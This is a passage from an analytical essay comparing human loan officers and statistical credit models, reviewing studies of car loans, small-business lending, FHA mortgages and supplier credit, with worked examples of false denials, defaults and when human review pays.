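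The advantage was also large just below one of the lender's limits. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. Above the limit, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, so the bid was less likely to win. According to Indarte's (2021) discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. They therefore had a reason to keep risky borrowers' loans just under the limit.

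Human-underwritten loans clustered just below the limit. Among the loans that underwriters made within 2.5 points of the limit, those just below it had a three-year default rate 6.5 points higher than the rest. The model's loans showed no such jump. Underwriters also charged interest rates 0.44 points lower than the model's on comparable loans just below the limit, but only 0.17 points lower just above it. Jansen and colleagues found no sign that anyone had inflated the value of the cars to bring loans under the limit.

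Indarte asks whether underwriters' pay might also explain the results for complex loans. If these loans are easier to manipulate, underwriters could do worse on them because of how they are paid and not because they struggle to analyse them. This matters because a lender can change how it pays underwriters without replacing them, but changing their pay would not enable them to weigh 100 facts at once.

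### Whether the model refused fewer good borrowers

The method with more repaid loans per application should have made fewer false denials. If each method received a million similar applications and the underwriters made 70,000 loans, the result depends on how many loans the model made.

| | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 70,000 | 53,550 | 16,450 |
| Model, same number of loans | 70,000 | 54,670 | 15,330 |
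| Model, 5% fewer loans | 66,500 | 51,940 | 14,560 |

If the model makes as many loans as the underwriters, it approves 1,120 more good borrowers than they do. That advantage disappears if it makes 2% fewer loans, and with 5% fewer it approves about 1,600 fewer good borrowers than the underwriters. The evidence on false approvals is stronger, because the model would have to make over 7% more loans than the underwriters before as many of its borrowers defaulted.

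The published figures are not precise enough to establish a difference of 2%. If each method received half the applications, the model lent to more good borrowers as long as it made at least 49.5% of the loans. Its share is 50.4% in the 2020 draft, but 48.8% in the published appendix, among the 122,000 loans in an analysis of dealers' neighbourhoods. According to the draft, the lender also sent more applications to the model near the end of the period, as managers grew more confident in it. That would raise the model's share of loans even if it approved no larger a proportion of applications.

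Auctions also make the data harder to interpret. Three to ten other lenders usually bid for the same loan, and the dealer picks the best offer, so a loan appears in the data only if this lender approved the application and then won the auction. One method could approve 500,000 applications and win 14% of them, while the other approves 350,000 and wins 20%. Both would end up with 70,000 loans, although the second would have refused 150,000 more people.

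Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in the draft that they did not see rejected loans. They took the similar numbers of loans as a sign that applications handled by the model were accepted or won about as often as those handled by underwriters. But the totals could also be similar if the model approved more people and a smaller share of them took the loan, which is plausible given its higher interest rates. The opposite is also possible. Gao, Yi and Zhang summarise the experiment in a footnote to *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* as finding that algorithms approved fewer car loans. If they are right, some of the reduction in defaults may have come from a stricter policy.

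The published appendix doesn't resolve the matter, because its tables of profits and defaults cover only loans that the lender made. One chart includes losing bids, but these were approved applications that went to a competitor, not refusals. The lender presumably knows how many applications each method approved, and those two numbers would remove much of the doubt.

Underpricing risk can raise the default rate on human-underwritten loans even when people and the model approve exactly the same applicants. Suppose an underwriter and the model would both approve a risky applicant, but the underwriter would offer 17% and the model 20%. If a competitor offers 18%, the applicant would take the underwriter's loan but not the model's. If the borrower then defaults, the default appears in the underwriter's record but not the model's.

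Indarte also points out that data on rejected applicants would help to confirm that the lender had assigned applications at random. The experiment is strong evidence that this lender earned more with the model and had fewer defaults on the loans it won, but it does not establish that the model turned away fewer people who would have repaid.

### Officers and a model with the same files

The car lender's underwriters had a financial reason to bend the rules, so their results reflect both poor incentives and limits on how much information people can handle. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) comes closer to isolating those limits. It examines a Chinese lender's unsecured loans to small businesses from 2011 to 2015. The loans averaged about $8,000, and all borrowers paid an effective rate of 24–25% a year.

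The officers worked at headquarters and did not look for customers; the lender randomly assigned applications to them. Their bonuses depended on the revenue from the loans they approved. They had 70 recorded facts about each borrower and photographs of the business, and they could phone the borrower, relatives or colleagues. If they approved an application, their main remaining decision was the size of the loan.

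Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment from the recorded facts alone, then used the rest to simulate a different allocation. Liu ranked each month's borrowers by predicted risk and reassigned the loan sizes that officers had approved that month. The safest borrower received the largest loan, the next safest the second largest, and so on, although nobody received more than they had requested. The lender would have lent about the same total to the same people, but its profit would have been at least 38% higher.

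That is a large gain, since the officers had all the model's information and more. But it comes from a simulation, in which Liu had to estimate how each borrower would have repaid a loan of a different size and assumed that the effect of size on repayment was linear. About 14% of approved borrowers turned down their loans, and cutting an offer from $9,000 to $4,000 would make borrowers about 12 percentage points more likely to turn it down. Liu did not adjust the main estimate for this.

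To find out why the officers did worse, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each of them. With categories such as industry split into separate variables, the model that predicted repayment used 147 variables, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. The officers also seemed to add up the good and bad points in a file without considering how they interacted. For example, a borrower's education might predict risk better in one industry than in another, and a model can find such patterns if it has enough loans to learn from.

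Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one extremely poor accounting figure, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid, so such a figure is a real but weak warning sign. If 20% of all borrowers default, these percentages imply a default rate of about 31% for those with an extremely poor figure and 18% for those without. Most borrowers with such a figure would still repay, yet the officers gave them loans that were too small.

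The simulation covers only people the lender had approved, so it cannot count false denials. The lender turned down more than half of its 32,000 applications a year. An officer who lends too little because of one bad figure may well refuse other applicants for the same reason, but Liu did not test this.

Liu also found that the part of the officers' decisions not explained by recorded facts helped to predict profit, which suggests that the photographs and phone calls were useful. Alarming figures distorted the officers' reading of the accounts, but also prompted them to gather more of this information. Liu's main conclusion in the version published in 2022 is still that the model substantially outperformed officers at processing hard information.

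### Mortgages that software could approve

More direct evidence about refusals comes from US mortgages. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders used automated systems from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two big buyers of American mortgages, for about two-thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) used to require a human underwriter for risky borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income, but in August 2016 it began to let software approve them.

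Gao and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after it. They used borrowers with higher scores, whom software could already approve, to estimate what would have happened without the new rule. They concluded that the rule increased the number of loans to people with scores below 620 by 10.3%. Lenders also refused fewer applicants in the affected group, even when the researchers compared each lender with itself. The extra loans were therefore not just due to more people applying or lenient lenders entering the market.

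The researchers found no clear change in missed payments among borrowers with similar scores and debts, but their results don't rule out an increase. For the borrowers whom the policy affected most, they estimated a fall of 0.65 percentage points, with a margin of error that also allows for a rise of about 1.6 points. The overall delinquency rate for low-score borrowers rose from an estimated 12.45% to 12.92% because the policy brought in more people with heavy debts.

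These figures give a rough idea of how the additional borrowers did. For every 100 low-score borrowers who would have received a loan anyway, the policy added 10.3. Delinquencies rose from 12.45 to 14.25, an increase of 1.8. If the original 100 borrowers behaved as they would have done under the old rule, the delinquency rate among the additional ones was

1.8 / 10.3 = 17%.

Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated rates, about 13% to 21% of the additional borrowers became delinquent. Roughly four in five kept up with their payments during the period studied, and many of them would presumably have been false denials under the old rule. These figures are approximate because the policy also let some existing borrowers take on more debt, so a few of the additional delinquencies may be theirs. Delinquent borrowers may also catch up, and borrowers who are up to date may default later.

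Whether these loans were worth making depends on who pays for the defaults. The FHA bears most of the loss and charges borrowers a premium. Gao and colleagues estimate that raising the annual premium by 0.018 percentage points would cover the additional risk, though safer borrowers would pay some of the increase. People who got a mortgage because of the policy also tended to move to areas with better-rated schools, a benefit that does not appear in a lender's accounts.

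The approval rate may have risen because human underwriters had been strict for fear of approving a loan that later went bad, and not because software judged risk better. The US government was suing lenders over delinquent FHA loans at the time, and a lender could expect less trouble over a loan that FHA-approved software had accepted. Gao and colleagues found that lending rose more at banks, which they expected to be more worried about regulators, than at other lenders. But if the underwriters' extra checks had been good at separating safe borrowers from risky ones, dropping those checks should have led to more missed payments among otherwise similar borrowers, and the researchers found no clear sign of that.

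Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, reports a similar result from another mortgage system. The system's operator had restricted automated evaluation for some applicants because of concerns about inaccurate data. When it lifted the restrictions, more people obtained mortgages, with no noticeable effect on credit risk.

The FHA case tested only automatic approval, because a person still reviewed every application that the software did not accept. The change could therefore prevent false denials but not add any. Many car lenders once did the reverse, letting software refuse loans but not approve them, according to the interviewer in WardsAuto's *Human Touch Can Smudge Lending Decisions, Says Exeter Finance CEO*. Under that arrangement, a person could catch the model's false approvals but not its false denials.

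## The case for keeping human judgement

A model has to treat two applicants alike if their files are identical. One restaurant owner may have just signed a large catering contract while another, with the same accounts and credit score, has fallen out with the landlord. A loan officer who talks to both may discover the difference. Supporters of human judgement argue that such cases are common, particularly in small-business lending, and that a more powerful model would not help because the files would still lack these facts.

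Employees can also pursue aims that a model was not trained on. A model that predicts late payment does not estimate how much a customer may order next year, although the lender may care more about that. Because a model is trained on past loans, its estimates can be badly wrong after a sudden change in the economy, until borrowers have repaid or defaulted on enough new loans. An employee who reads that a local factory is closing can become more cautious the same day.

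None of these arguments requires people to be better than a model at weighing recorded facts. Someone can accept that the model beat the underwriters in the randomised car-loan experiment and still believe that a person who sees the model's estimate and knows something the model doesn't will decide better than the model alone.

### What an interview has to achieve

The value of soft information depends on how well an officer uses it and how much it costs to collect. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 20% of a group of 200 applicants would default. The break-even default rate is 16.7%, so the model rejects them all, and approving them all would lose $40,000. But half of these applicants have a true risk of 8%, for reasons that do not appear in their files, and the other half have a true risk of 32%.

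An officer who interviewed everyone and sorted them perfectly would approve the 100 safer applicants. About 92 would repay, and the loans would earn $52,000. If each interview cost $100, the lender would keep $32,000.

An officer who sorted only three-quarters of each group correctly would approve 75 of the safer applicants and 25 of the riskier ones. About 86 of these borrowers would repay, so the officer would still prevent many false denials. But the loans would earn $16,000 and the interviews would cost $20,000, so the lender would lose $4,000.

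### A Chinese lender that brought back its officers

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang province. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and then an AI model made them alone. In mid-2023 the lender hired new officers and gave them the final decision, partly because Chinese regulators had capped interest rates. The model had been charging risky borrowers higher rates, and once the cap limited this, it refused so many applicants that the business struggled to grow.

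Under the new arrangement, a customer officer helps the applicant with the form, and the model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also recommends a loan amount, interest rate and term, even when it recommends refusal. A loan officer then meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour before making the decision.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also set more generous terms than the model did.

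| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' loans earned 1.7% less than the researchers estimated they would have earned on the model's terms. The average shortfall was about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers did better than the model on 52% of loans, but their bad decisions cost more than their good ones gained. After the researchers capped extreme values, the best result was a gain of 11% of the amount lent and the worst was a loss of 27%.

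The researchers left out about a quarter of the year's loans because these had not finished when the data were collected. If officers had extended many of those loans well beyond the length the model recommended, the results exclude some of the officers' most generous decisions.

### What the profit estimate assumes

The researchers knew what borrowers had repaid on the officers' terms, but they had to estimate what would have happened on the model's. In one example, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer set it at 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it, and the lender earned 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule, earning the lender 3,491 yuan. They therefore attributed a gain of 2.4% of the amount lent to the officer,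 which came mainly from lending twice as much to someone who repaid.

The assumption causes more trouble when a borrower defaults. Suppose an officer lends 200,000 yuan where the model would have lent 100,000, and the borrower stops paying halfway through. The calculation assumes that the borrower would also have stopped halfway through repaying the smaller loan. If the borrower could have afforded the smaller loan, the officer's larger one caused the default, yet the estimate still attributes half the loss to the model. Liu, in a discussion also called *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, considers this the most troubling assumption in the study, because it implies that the model's choice of terms contains no information about default.

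The officers may therefore have cost the lender more than estimated. But the estimate could also be too high, because officers charged less and gave borrowers longer to repay, which may have prevented some defaults that would have happened on the model's terms. The calculation also excludes the officers' pay.

### Whether the model's refusals were errors

An interest-rate cap can make a profitable loan too risky to offer. If the cap cuts the profit on a repaid loan from $1,000 to $700 and a default still costs $5,000, the break-even default probability falls from 16.7% to 12.3%, so an applicant with a 15% risk is no longer worth approving. About 85 in every 100 such applicants would repay, so refusing them produces many false denials, but the refusals are reasonable. A loan officer could not lend to them profitably either without knowing which ones were safer.

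The estimated profit on the model's terms cannot show whether the Chinese lender's model was reasonable in its refusals, because the estimate assumes that refused applicants received loans the model would not have made. The profit on the loans that officers actually made is more informative. Chen and colleagues report that overrides earned less than loans that both the officer and the model approved, but they don't say how much less. For the overrides to have earned nothing on average, the other 39% of loans would have had to earn about 33,600 yuan each. That seems unlikely, since a full year's interest on the average credit limit was about 23,500 yuan. The overrides therefore probably made money before staff costs. If so, the model had refused many people to whom the lender could lend profitably, even at low interest rates.

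The study does not show that most of the model's refusals were wrong, because it covers only approved loans and does not show how many refusals the officers upheld. If they reversed one in ten, they may have found the few good applicants in a group that the model was mostly right to refuse. If they reversed nearly all of them, they had much the same effect as a looser cutoff, which the lender could have set without hiring anyone. The study also has no comparison group of applicants for whom the lender only loosened the model's cutoff.

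The data also exclude applicants whom the model would have approved but the officers refused. Liu suggests that the lender publish the figure. Liu would not worry much if it were below 5%, but at 20–30% the study's findings about when officers add value would need stronger caveats.

### When the officers helped and when they did harm

Officers at this lender write comments to justify their decisions, which gave Chen and colleagues a rare view of the soft information the officers used. One officer noted that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, and another that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. The researchers measured how the officers' contribution to profit varied with such comments and with the circumstances of the decision. The next table gives the differences in percentage points of the amount lent.

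| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Unusually long comment | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Comment mentions suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 |
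| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Rate no higher than the customer officer suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual that day | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| Half-hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 |

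The comments support the claim that officers have useful information that the model lacks. The gains were generally larger when officers overrode a refusal than when they agreed with an approval, as expected if soft information helps identify people the model misclassifies.

Personal ties had the opposite effect. The researchers suspect that an officer who accepts a customer officer's suggested rate, or goes below it, is often doing a colleague a favour. Targets mattered because officers who approve more loans tend to earn larger bonuses. Managers had put up a large screen showing each officer's progress in real time. If the association with falling behind target is causal, this pressure cost the lender an average of 0.55 × 0.70, or about 0.39% of the amount lent. That is most of the officers' shortfall against the model. The lender could presumably remove much of it by taking down the screen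 and changing the targets.

Complex cases, especially those of borrowers with other debts, worsened the officers' decisions more than fatigue did, even though the officers could see the model's recommendation.

These are associations, and Liu gives a reason to think the benefits of soft information look larger than they are. An officer who hears about a supportive son and still has doubts may refuse the application, which then drops out of the data, so the sample contains the cases in which the officer found the favourable information convincing. The listed features also explain little of the variation in officers' results. The most they explained was about 2%, in the analysis of borrowers with loans elsewhere.

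In July 2024, the lender began to evaluate officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. Soft information then became more valuable, and Friday deadlines and officers' ties to the borrower's province no longer had a clear effect. Pressure from colleagues still did harm, and complexity and fatigue mattered more, perhaps because officers were thinking harder about each case. All the officers moved to the new policy at once, so other changes during 2024 could explain part of the difference.

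### Overrides at German savings banks

The Chinese study has no data on refusals. Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, had records of more than a million applications to German savings banks, including refused ones. They found that discretion was widespread and economically significant.

Discretion mattered most for existing customers and for people of medium credit quality. Officers relied mainly on soft information when customers had no credit history, as with some younger people, and mainly on hard information, such as how heavily someone used a credit line, for everyone else. A better model could take over the corrections based on hard information, because the bank already has the figures.

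Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. Since the score had marked these borrowers as worse risks, this suggests that the officers' judgement added something. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans, 200 of them because officers overrode the score, and 5% of each group default. Without the overrides, the bank would make 800 loans with the same default rate and would refuse 190 people who would have repaid.

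If a bank's cutoff was so strict that everyone just below it would have repaid as reliably as people just above it, officers could have got the same result by picking among those below it at random. Finding no evidence of a difference between the two groups also does not show that they performed equally well.

The finding covers only cases where officers approved people whom the score would have refused. If officers also refused people whom the score would have approved, the banks never learned whether those people would have repaid. Those refusals could have created more false denials than the approvals prevented.

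### Where soft information loses its value

Soft information is hard to pass on, even within one organisation. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) studied a bank that used credit scores but let staff add soft information at several stages. Firms that applied to branches far from the office with final authority received less credit than firms with the same score at nearer branches. Letting the person who met the applicant decide avoids this problem, but it also gives loan officers more freedom to help a friend or reach a target.

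Lenders may need this kind of discretion less than they used to. *Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011) reports that discretion mattered most for small, unsecured loans to small firms that lenders knew little about, but that it had become less important over time in small loans to these firms. Lenders used it widely to set interest rates, but it played only a minor part in whether they granted a loan. At the German savings banks, by contrast, discretion over approvals was widespread.

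Applicants can also learn to produce the signals that lenders look for. According to *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, borrowers' use of ChatGPT would more than double the rate of false approvals, raising it by 8.3 percentage points, if lenders kept judging applications as before. The damage is smaller when lenders adapt. Loan officers who once learned something from a well-written explanation may now have to question applicants directly.

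### Suppliers with a slider

A supplier that delivers goods now and accepts payment later is also a lender. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 such lenders on the platform Credit2B. The platform uses a neural network to predict whether each customer will pay late. It turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line, which is the most the supplier should let the customer owe.

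On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider, with instructions to move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. The slider started at the model's recommendation. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers in both groups already had some freedom to depart from the model. The amount a customer owed differed from the recommended credit line by 62% on average. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than human judgement with a model alone.

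Suppliers with the slider moved 18% further from the model than suppliers without it, but their total lending did not change. They made many small reductions and fewer large increases, which shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. The platform did not save the slider's position, so Costello and colleagues inferred these changes from what customers owed. The pattern suggests that staff believed they knew of customers whom the model had seriously underrated, and offset the extra credit by reducing other customers' lines.

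Their beliefs seem to have been right on average. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among customers of the suppliers with sliders, and fewer of these customers' debts went to collection agencies. Their scores from Experian, which did not use Credit2B's data, also rose two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

The gains came almost entirely from private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Extra discretion made no clear difference for publicly traded companies or for private firms on social media, apparently because the model already had enough information about them. Models can now use more kinds of data, but officers' soft information still seemed to help the Chinese lender in 2024, when its model could read text and images.

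Two months is a short time, and the main measure counts payments up to 30 days late, many of which customers presumably made in the end. The researchers did not preregister the customer groups they compared, although they chose them based on earlier theory. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board, as the paper discloses, and the company helped design and introduce the slider.

### Taking a risk to win a customer

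More discretion led to worse results with customers who bought from many suppliers. These customers paid later, more of their debts went to collection, and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points compared with those in the control group. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers knowingly accepted more risk to win business from competitors.

Giving credit to a risky customer can be a sensible choice. If goods sell for $10,000 and cost $7,000 to supply, the supplier earns $3,000 when the customer pays and loses $7,000 when the customer does not, so the break-even default probability is 30%. If a customer who pays also brings another $2,000 in profit from later orders, the break-even probability rises to 5,000 / 12,000, or 41.7%. A supplier that then gives credit to customers with a 35% risk of default will make many false approvals and still come out ahead.

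Orders grew 68% more at the suppliers with sliders. But the researchers could measure orders only for each supplier as a whole, so they cannot show that the growth came from the customers the suppliers competed for. The size of the increase is also hard to explain, because these suppliers gave no more credit in total than before. Some of the order data came from customers' own projections, and some of those orders may never have become sales.

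Even if the effect is real, it does not prove that only a person can weigh future sales against risk. The model predicted late payment because its developers trained it to. A supplier that recorded the expected value of each customer's future orders could set a different cutoff for each customer. Human judgement has a greater advantage where nobody has recorded those values, or where they depend on something a salesperson heard recently.

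### Car loans in the pandemic

The randomised car-loan experiment ended before 2020, so it can't show how people and models compare in a crisis. Khoei compared borrowers on either side of the credit scores at which Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance arms become more likely to automate a decision. The comparison covered 179,968 loans made between 2018 and 2022 to borrowers within 20 points of a threshold. Khoei checked that incomes and the use of co-signers did not also jump at the thresholds.

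Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans had similar default rates. This fits the earlier experiment, because the thresholds are at fairly high scores, where the model's advantage was smaller. After the pandemic began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to defaults on human-underwritten loans.

| Time since the loan was made | Relative rise in defaults on automated loans | Average default rate in the sample |
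|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% |

These increases are very large compared with the average default rates because few loans changed treatment at the thresholds. During the pandemic, a score just above the threshold made automation only about 5.6 percentage points more likely, and the method attributes the whole difference in defaults to that small group. An effect of 14.3 points therefore corresponds to a difference in default rates of only about 0.8 points between all the borrowers just above a threshold and all those just below it. If something other than automation had added even 0.2 points to that difference, the estimate would be about 3.6 points too high. The evidence that automated loans did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

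Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods. Defaults rose more at the fully automated lenders, by 1.2 percentage points after 12 months, 1.9 after 24 and 2.6 after 36. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low scores or loans that were large for the car. These figures are more believable than those from the first comparison, and they cover riskier borrowers. But even before the pandemic, the fully automated lenders made longer loans to people with somewhat lower incomes, who may have suffered more from the shock however their loans were approved.

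The gap in defaults around the thresholds narrowed over the following years. Khoei attributes this to lenders updating their models once they had data on how pandemic borrowers repaid. If so, the underwriters' advantage was temporary, though a lender could lose a lot of money before updating its model.

### Whether the underwriters also refused more good borrowers

After the pandemic began, automated car loans became longer and larger, both in amount and relative to the car's value, compared with human-underwritten ones. Khoei concludes that underwriters had tightened their standards. They may have realised that government support was temporarily raising people's credit scores, and they could anticipate layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. The loan records do not contain their reasons. The same gap would appear if the automated systems had started offering more generous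 terms, but Khoei considers this less likely because online business lenders kept their terms almost unchanged then.

Automated loans also became relatively expensive. Khoei suggests that lenders were trying to cover the extra risk, and acknowledges that the higher rates may themselves explain some of the increase in defaults. That part of the increase would be little evidence of who was better at judging borrowers.

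Tighter standards can both reduce defaults and increase false denials. In the next table, a lender receives 1,000 applications during a crisis and either keeps its old standards or tightens them. As in the earlier examples, a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000.

| | Old standards | Tighter standards |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 700 |
| Repaid | 846 | 679 |
| Defaulted | 54 | 21 |
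| Default rate | 6% | 3% |
| Profit | $576,000 | $574,000 |

Tightening halves the default rate but leaves the lender slightly worse off, and 167 more people who would have repaid get no loan. Khoei's data include only loans that lenders made, so they could come from a lender like this one. They could also come from underwriters who refused no additional applicants and prevented defaults by offering smaller loans. Even then, a buyer who could not raise the larger down payment would have gone without the car. To tell which explanation is right, we would need the number of applications that each method received and approved, which is also missing from the randomised experiment.

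The study does give lenders a practical reason to keep some underwriters. When the pandemic began, lenders that used both human and automated underwriting cut the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei attributes this to staffing, since existing underwriters had little spare time and new ones take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to pass applications to. A lender that wants human judgement in a crisis therefore has to keep paying underwriters in years when they may add little.

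### Online lenders in March 2020

*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studies a platform that passes small firms' applications to dozens of online lenders, which rely on statistical models and hard information. In March 2020, applications rose to more than double the usual number, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Yet by the end of the month, loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of their peak.

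The lenders kept offering almost the same terms and did not shift credit towards applicants with higher scores. Then many of them stopped lending altogether. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that lenders went on using their models until they realised the models no longer suited the economy. In the abstract of an earlier draft, the researchers had called this only the likely reason.

Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz had previously favoured a different explanation for the same events. In *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), they argued that the lenders had mostly run out of money. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow from banks and sell their loans to investors. Both sources of money can disappear when existing loans lose value. The lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally stopped lending first, as they would if losses on old loans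 were using up their funds. Cautious lenders also continued to make offers to applicants whom normally lenient lenders had turned down. If the applicants had become too risky, the cautious lenders should have been the first to refuse them.

In that earlier version, the probability that an applicant with given characteristics received an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March. About 34 in every 100 applicants would therefore have received an offer at the start of the month but not at the end. Some of them would have defaulted during the lockdowns, so not all 34 were wrongly refused. But many would presumably have repaid, because a lender that stops lending refuses its best applicants along with its worst.

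Loan officers could have helped a lender that retreated because it no longer trusted its model, by examining applicants one at a time, but not a lender that had no money to lend. Bank lending to small firms did not noticeably fall, but this does not show that human judgement made the difference. Many banks knew their borrowers, but deposits also tend to flow into banks during a crisis.

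## The case for sending only some applications to a person

A model may weigh recorded facts better than any employee, while an underwriter who calls the applicant may learn something that isn't in the file. If both are true, the lender should let the model decide the clear applications and pay underwriters to examine the rest. An underwriter who receives ten files a day instead of a hundred has time to question an odd figure or call a landlord.

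The value of a review depends on the applicant's risk. Suppose a reviewer could find out for certain whether each applicant would repay. The next table shows the most that such a review could add to the lender's expected profit, using the same profit and loss per loan as in the earlier examples.

| Default probability | Model's decision | Most a review could add |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | $100 |
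| 10% | Approve | $500 |
| 16.7% | Break-even | $833 |
| 30% | Refuse | $700 |
| 50% | Refuse | $500 |
| 90% | Refuse | $100 |

When applicants have a 2% chance of default, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only one default in 50 applications, and at 90% the reviewer would find only one good borrower in ten. Real reviewers are far from perfect, so a review costing $100 would lose money at either risk level. The possible gain from review is largest at the break-even point, and supporters of referral want people to spend their time on applications near it.

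### Ways of choosing the applications

The simplest rule is to send a person the applications whose scores fall in a band around the cutoff. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice at German banks for consumer loans of up to about a million euros. Software rates each application green, yellow or red. Front-desk staff generally approve green applications and reject red ones. Yellow applications, for which the software has no clear recommendation, go to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

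A score can also determine what kind of review an applicant gets. *Out of Balance?* describes a lender to small entrepreneurs whose guidelines use a risk score to recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting. Wells Fargo is defending a class action over one of its scoring algorithms. The bank describes the algorithm as an internal tool that sends higher-risk applicants to more experienced staff, according to *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025).

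Another rule is to refer applicants to a person when the model has little or conflicting data about them. Suppose a model gives two people a 10% chance of default, based on thousands of borrowers similar to the first person but only a dozen similar to the second. The first estimate is probably close, but the second person's true risk could easily be 3% or 30%. A reviewer therefore has more to discover about the second person.

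A lender can also give every refused applicant a second review, or let staff and applicants ask for one. The rules differ in which errors a reviewer can correct.

| Rule for referral | Errors a reviewer can correct | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Score near the cutoff | Both kinds, among borderline applicants | Large mistakes that put an applicant far from the cutoff |
| Little or conflicting data | Both kinds, among unusual applicants | Mistakes about applicants who look ordinary |
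| Every refusal | False denials | All the model's false approvals |
| Requests by staff or applicants | Mostly false denials, since few people contest an approval | Errors that nobody notices |

### When an override pays

The strict lender in the first table of cutoffs refused 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 210 of those 300 (70%) would have repaid. Suppose a reviewer goes through the 300 and approves 40.

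| Repay | Default | Profit from the 40 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 12 | −$32,000 |
| 33 | 7 | −$2,000 |
| 34 | 6 | $4,000 |
| 38 | 2 | $28,000 |

The overrides make money only if at least 34 of the 40 borrowers repay. A reviewer who chose at random would approve about 28 who repay and 12 who default, so the lender would lose about $32,000 even though 70% of the overrides turned out well. A manager who grades reviewers by the share of their overrides that turn out well has to compare that share with the break-even rate of 83.3%, not with 50%.

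For the profit on good borrowers to cover the loss on bad ones, the reviewer must be at least 2.1 times as likely to approve a refused applicant who would repay as one who would default (5 × 90 / 210 ≈ 2.1).

Staff time increases the number of applicants who must repay for review to be worthwhile. If each review costs $50, reviewing all 300 files costs $15,000, and 36 of the 40 must repay. The reviewer's task is easier if they see only the 100 refused applicants nearest the cutoff, because a larger share of that group, 75, would have repaid. Those reviews would cost $5,000, and 35 of the 40 would have to repay. But the other 200 refused applicants, 135 of whom would have repaid, would not be reviewed.

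The gains and losses are reversed when a reviewer refuses people whom the model approved. If a reviewer refuses 40 such people, the lender gives up $1,000 on each one who would have repaid and saves $5,000 on each one who would have defaulted. The lender comes out ahead if just 7 of the 40 would have defaulted, so a reviewer's refusals can be profitable even when most of them, here 33, are false denials. Refusing profitably takes about as much skill as profitably approving people whom the model refused, because defaulters are rare among the people the model approves.

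### Difficult cases and missing facts

Referral can send people the cases they handle worst. The underwriters in *Rise of the Machines* and the officers at the Chinese lender studied by Chen and colleagues did worse than the model on complex loans.

A supporter of referral can reply that a case may be difficult because the file contains many facts that point in different directions, or because it lacks the fact that matters. A model is likely to do better with the first kind of case, while the second needs someone who can ask for the missing fact. The suppliers' experiment by Costello and colleagues fits this distinction, since discretion helped mainly with poorly documented firms. A lender cannot tell from a score near the cutoff which kind of difficulty it faces.

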